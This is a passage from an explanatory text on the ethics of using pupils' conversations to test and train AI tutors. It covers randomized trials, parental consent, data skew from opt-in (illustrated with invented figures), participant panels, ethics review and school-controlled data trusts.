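But giving every pupil an untested tutor is also an experiment, and a badly designed one because it has no comparison group. In the Turkish trial, students who used the unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam. A school that had bought that chatbot without testing it might have kept it for years. The trial exposed some students to this harm for four sessions, but it could spare many others a longer exposure.

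Much of the disagreement is about whether randomizing adds risk. If a teacher could properly give Lena either of two hints, choosing between them by chance doesn't make either one worse. The Dutch trial was close to this case, because education experts had checked the prompts the router selected from. The argument is weaker when one version is a newly trained model whose behavior nobody has checked, or when researchers have good reason to think one group will learn less. Some people will object to being in a trial whatever the risk, and they are entitled to know they are in one.

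For low-risk comparisons, it seems reasonable to tell families in advance and let them refuse without losing access to the tutor. Training on conversations should have a separate opt-in because it is much harder to undo.

### The cost of asking

Opt-in consent gives families the most control, but it can skew the data. Suppose half of a school's pupils speak its language at home and half are still learning it. A brief hint leads to success on a later problem for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, while a fuller explanation works for 55% of both. Across the whole school, the explanation works for 55% of pupils and the hint for 50%.

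Now suppose 60% of the first group's parents opt in but only 15% of the second group's, perhaps because the form is hard for them to read. The developer gets records from 300 pupils in the first group and 75 in the second. In these records the hint succeeds 62% of the time, so training would favour the reply that is worse for the school as a whole. (All these numbers are invented.)

Weighting the smaller group more heavily, as with missing ratings, brings the hint's success rate back to 50%. The estimate becomes less precise, because the 375 weighted pupils give only about as much information as 240 chosen evenly. Translating the form and having a teacher explain it would address the cause.

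Skewed data can make the resulting tutor worse for families who refuse, but it is not a good reason to skip consent. The benefits of taking part are also uneven. Lena's conversations might improve a product that her school then has to pay for, while schools that contributed nothing get the same improvement. A district could bargain for a lower price, for publication of the results, or for a tutor tested on pupils like its own.

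### Panels, ethics review and data trusts

A developer can obtain records from a paid or volunteer **panel**, whose members agree to detailed logging and regular tests. The developer can explain each new use of the data to them and give them a supervised exam weeks later. Panels are therefore better suited to measuring later learning, the scarcest signal, than to collecting routine clicks. A few hundred families are also easier to keep informed than a million users. But volunteers may be unusually motivated, and payment can put pressure on poorer families, so the developer should recruit from different kinds of school and keep payments modest.

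**Ethics review** gives the decision about risk to people who don't gain from the product. A university board can require parental permission, stopping rules and an alternative for pupils who decline. It can also approve a low-risk study without individual consent when asking everyone would be impractical. In the United States, though, federal rules mainly cover government-funded research and exempt much research on normal teaching practices, so a company's internal product tests often get no outside review.

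A board can also review a fixed comparison more easily than continual training. It could read all 20 prompts available to the Dutch router, but not every reply that a tuned model might write after its next update. For continual training, it would need to set limits on what the developer may reward and see the results of regular checks.

In a **school-controlled data trust**, an independent body holds the records and decides who may use them. Its trustees might include teachers, parents and older students. The trust could keep the transcripts on its own computers, run a developer's training program there, and check the finished model for memorized text before releasing it. It could also match test scores across several companies' tutors and keep some questions hidden from all of them. In 2024 the British government announced a related project, a store of curriculum documents, lesson plans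 and anonymized pupil assessments that AI companies could use for training.

A trust would give schools more bargaining power than each has alone, but it would be expensive to run and would create a single large target for thieves. It also wouldn't replace consent where the law requires it. Trustees can refuse a harmful use on behalf of every family, but a family that objects to a use the trustees approve still needs a way to keep its child's records out.
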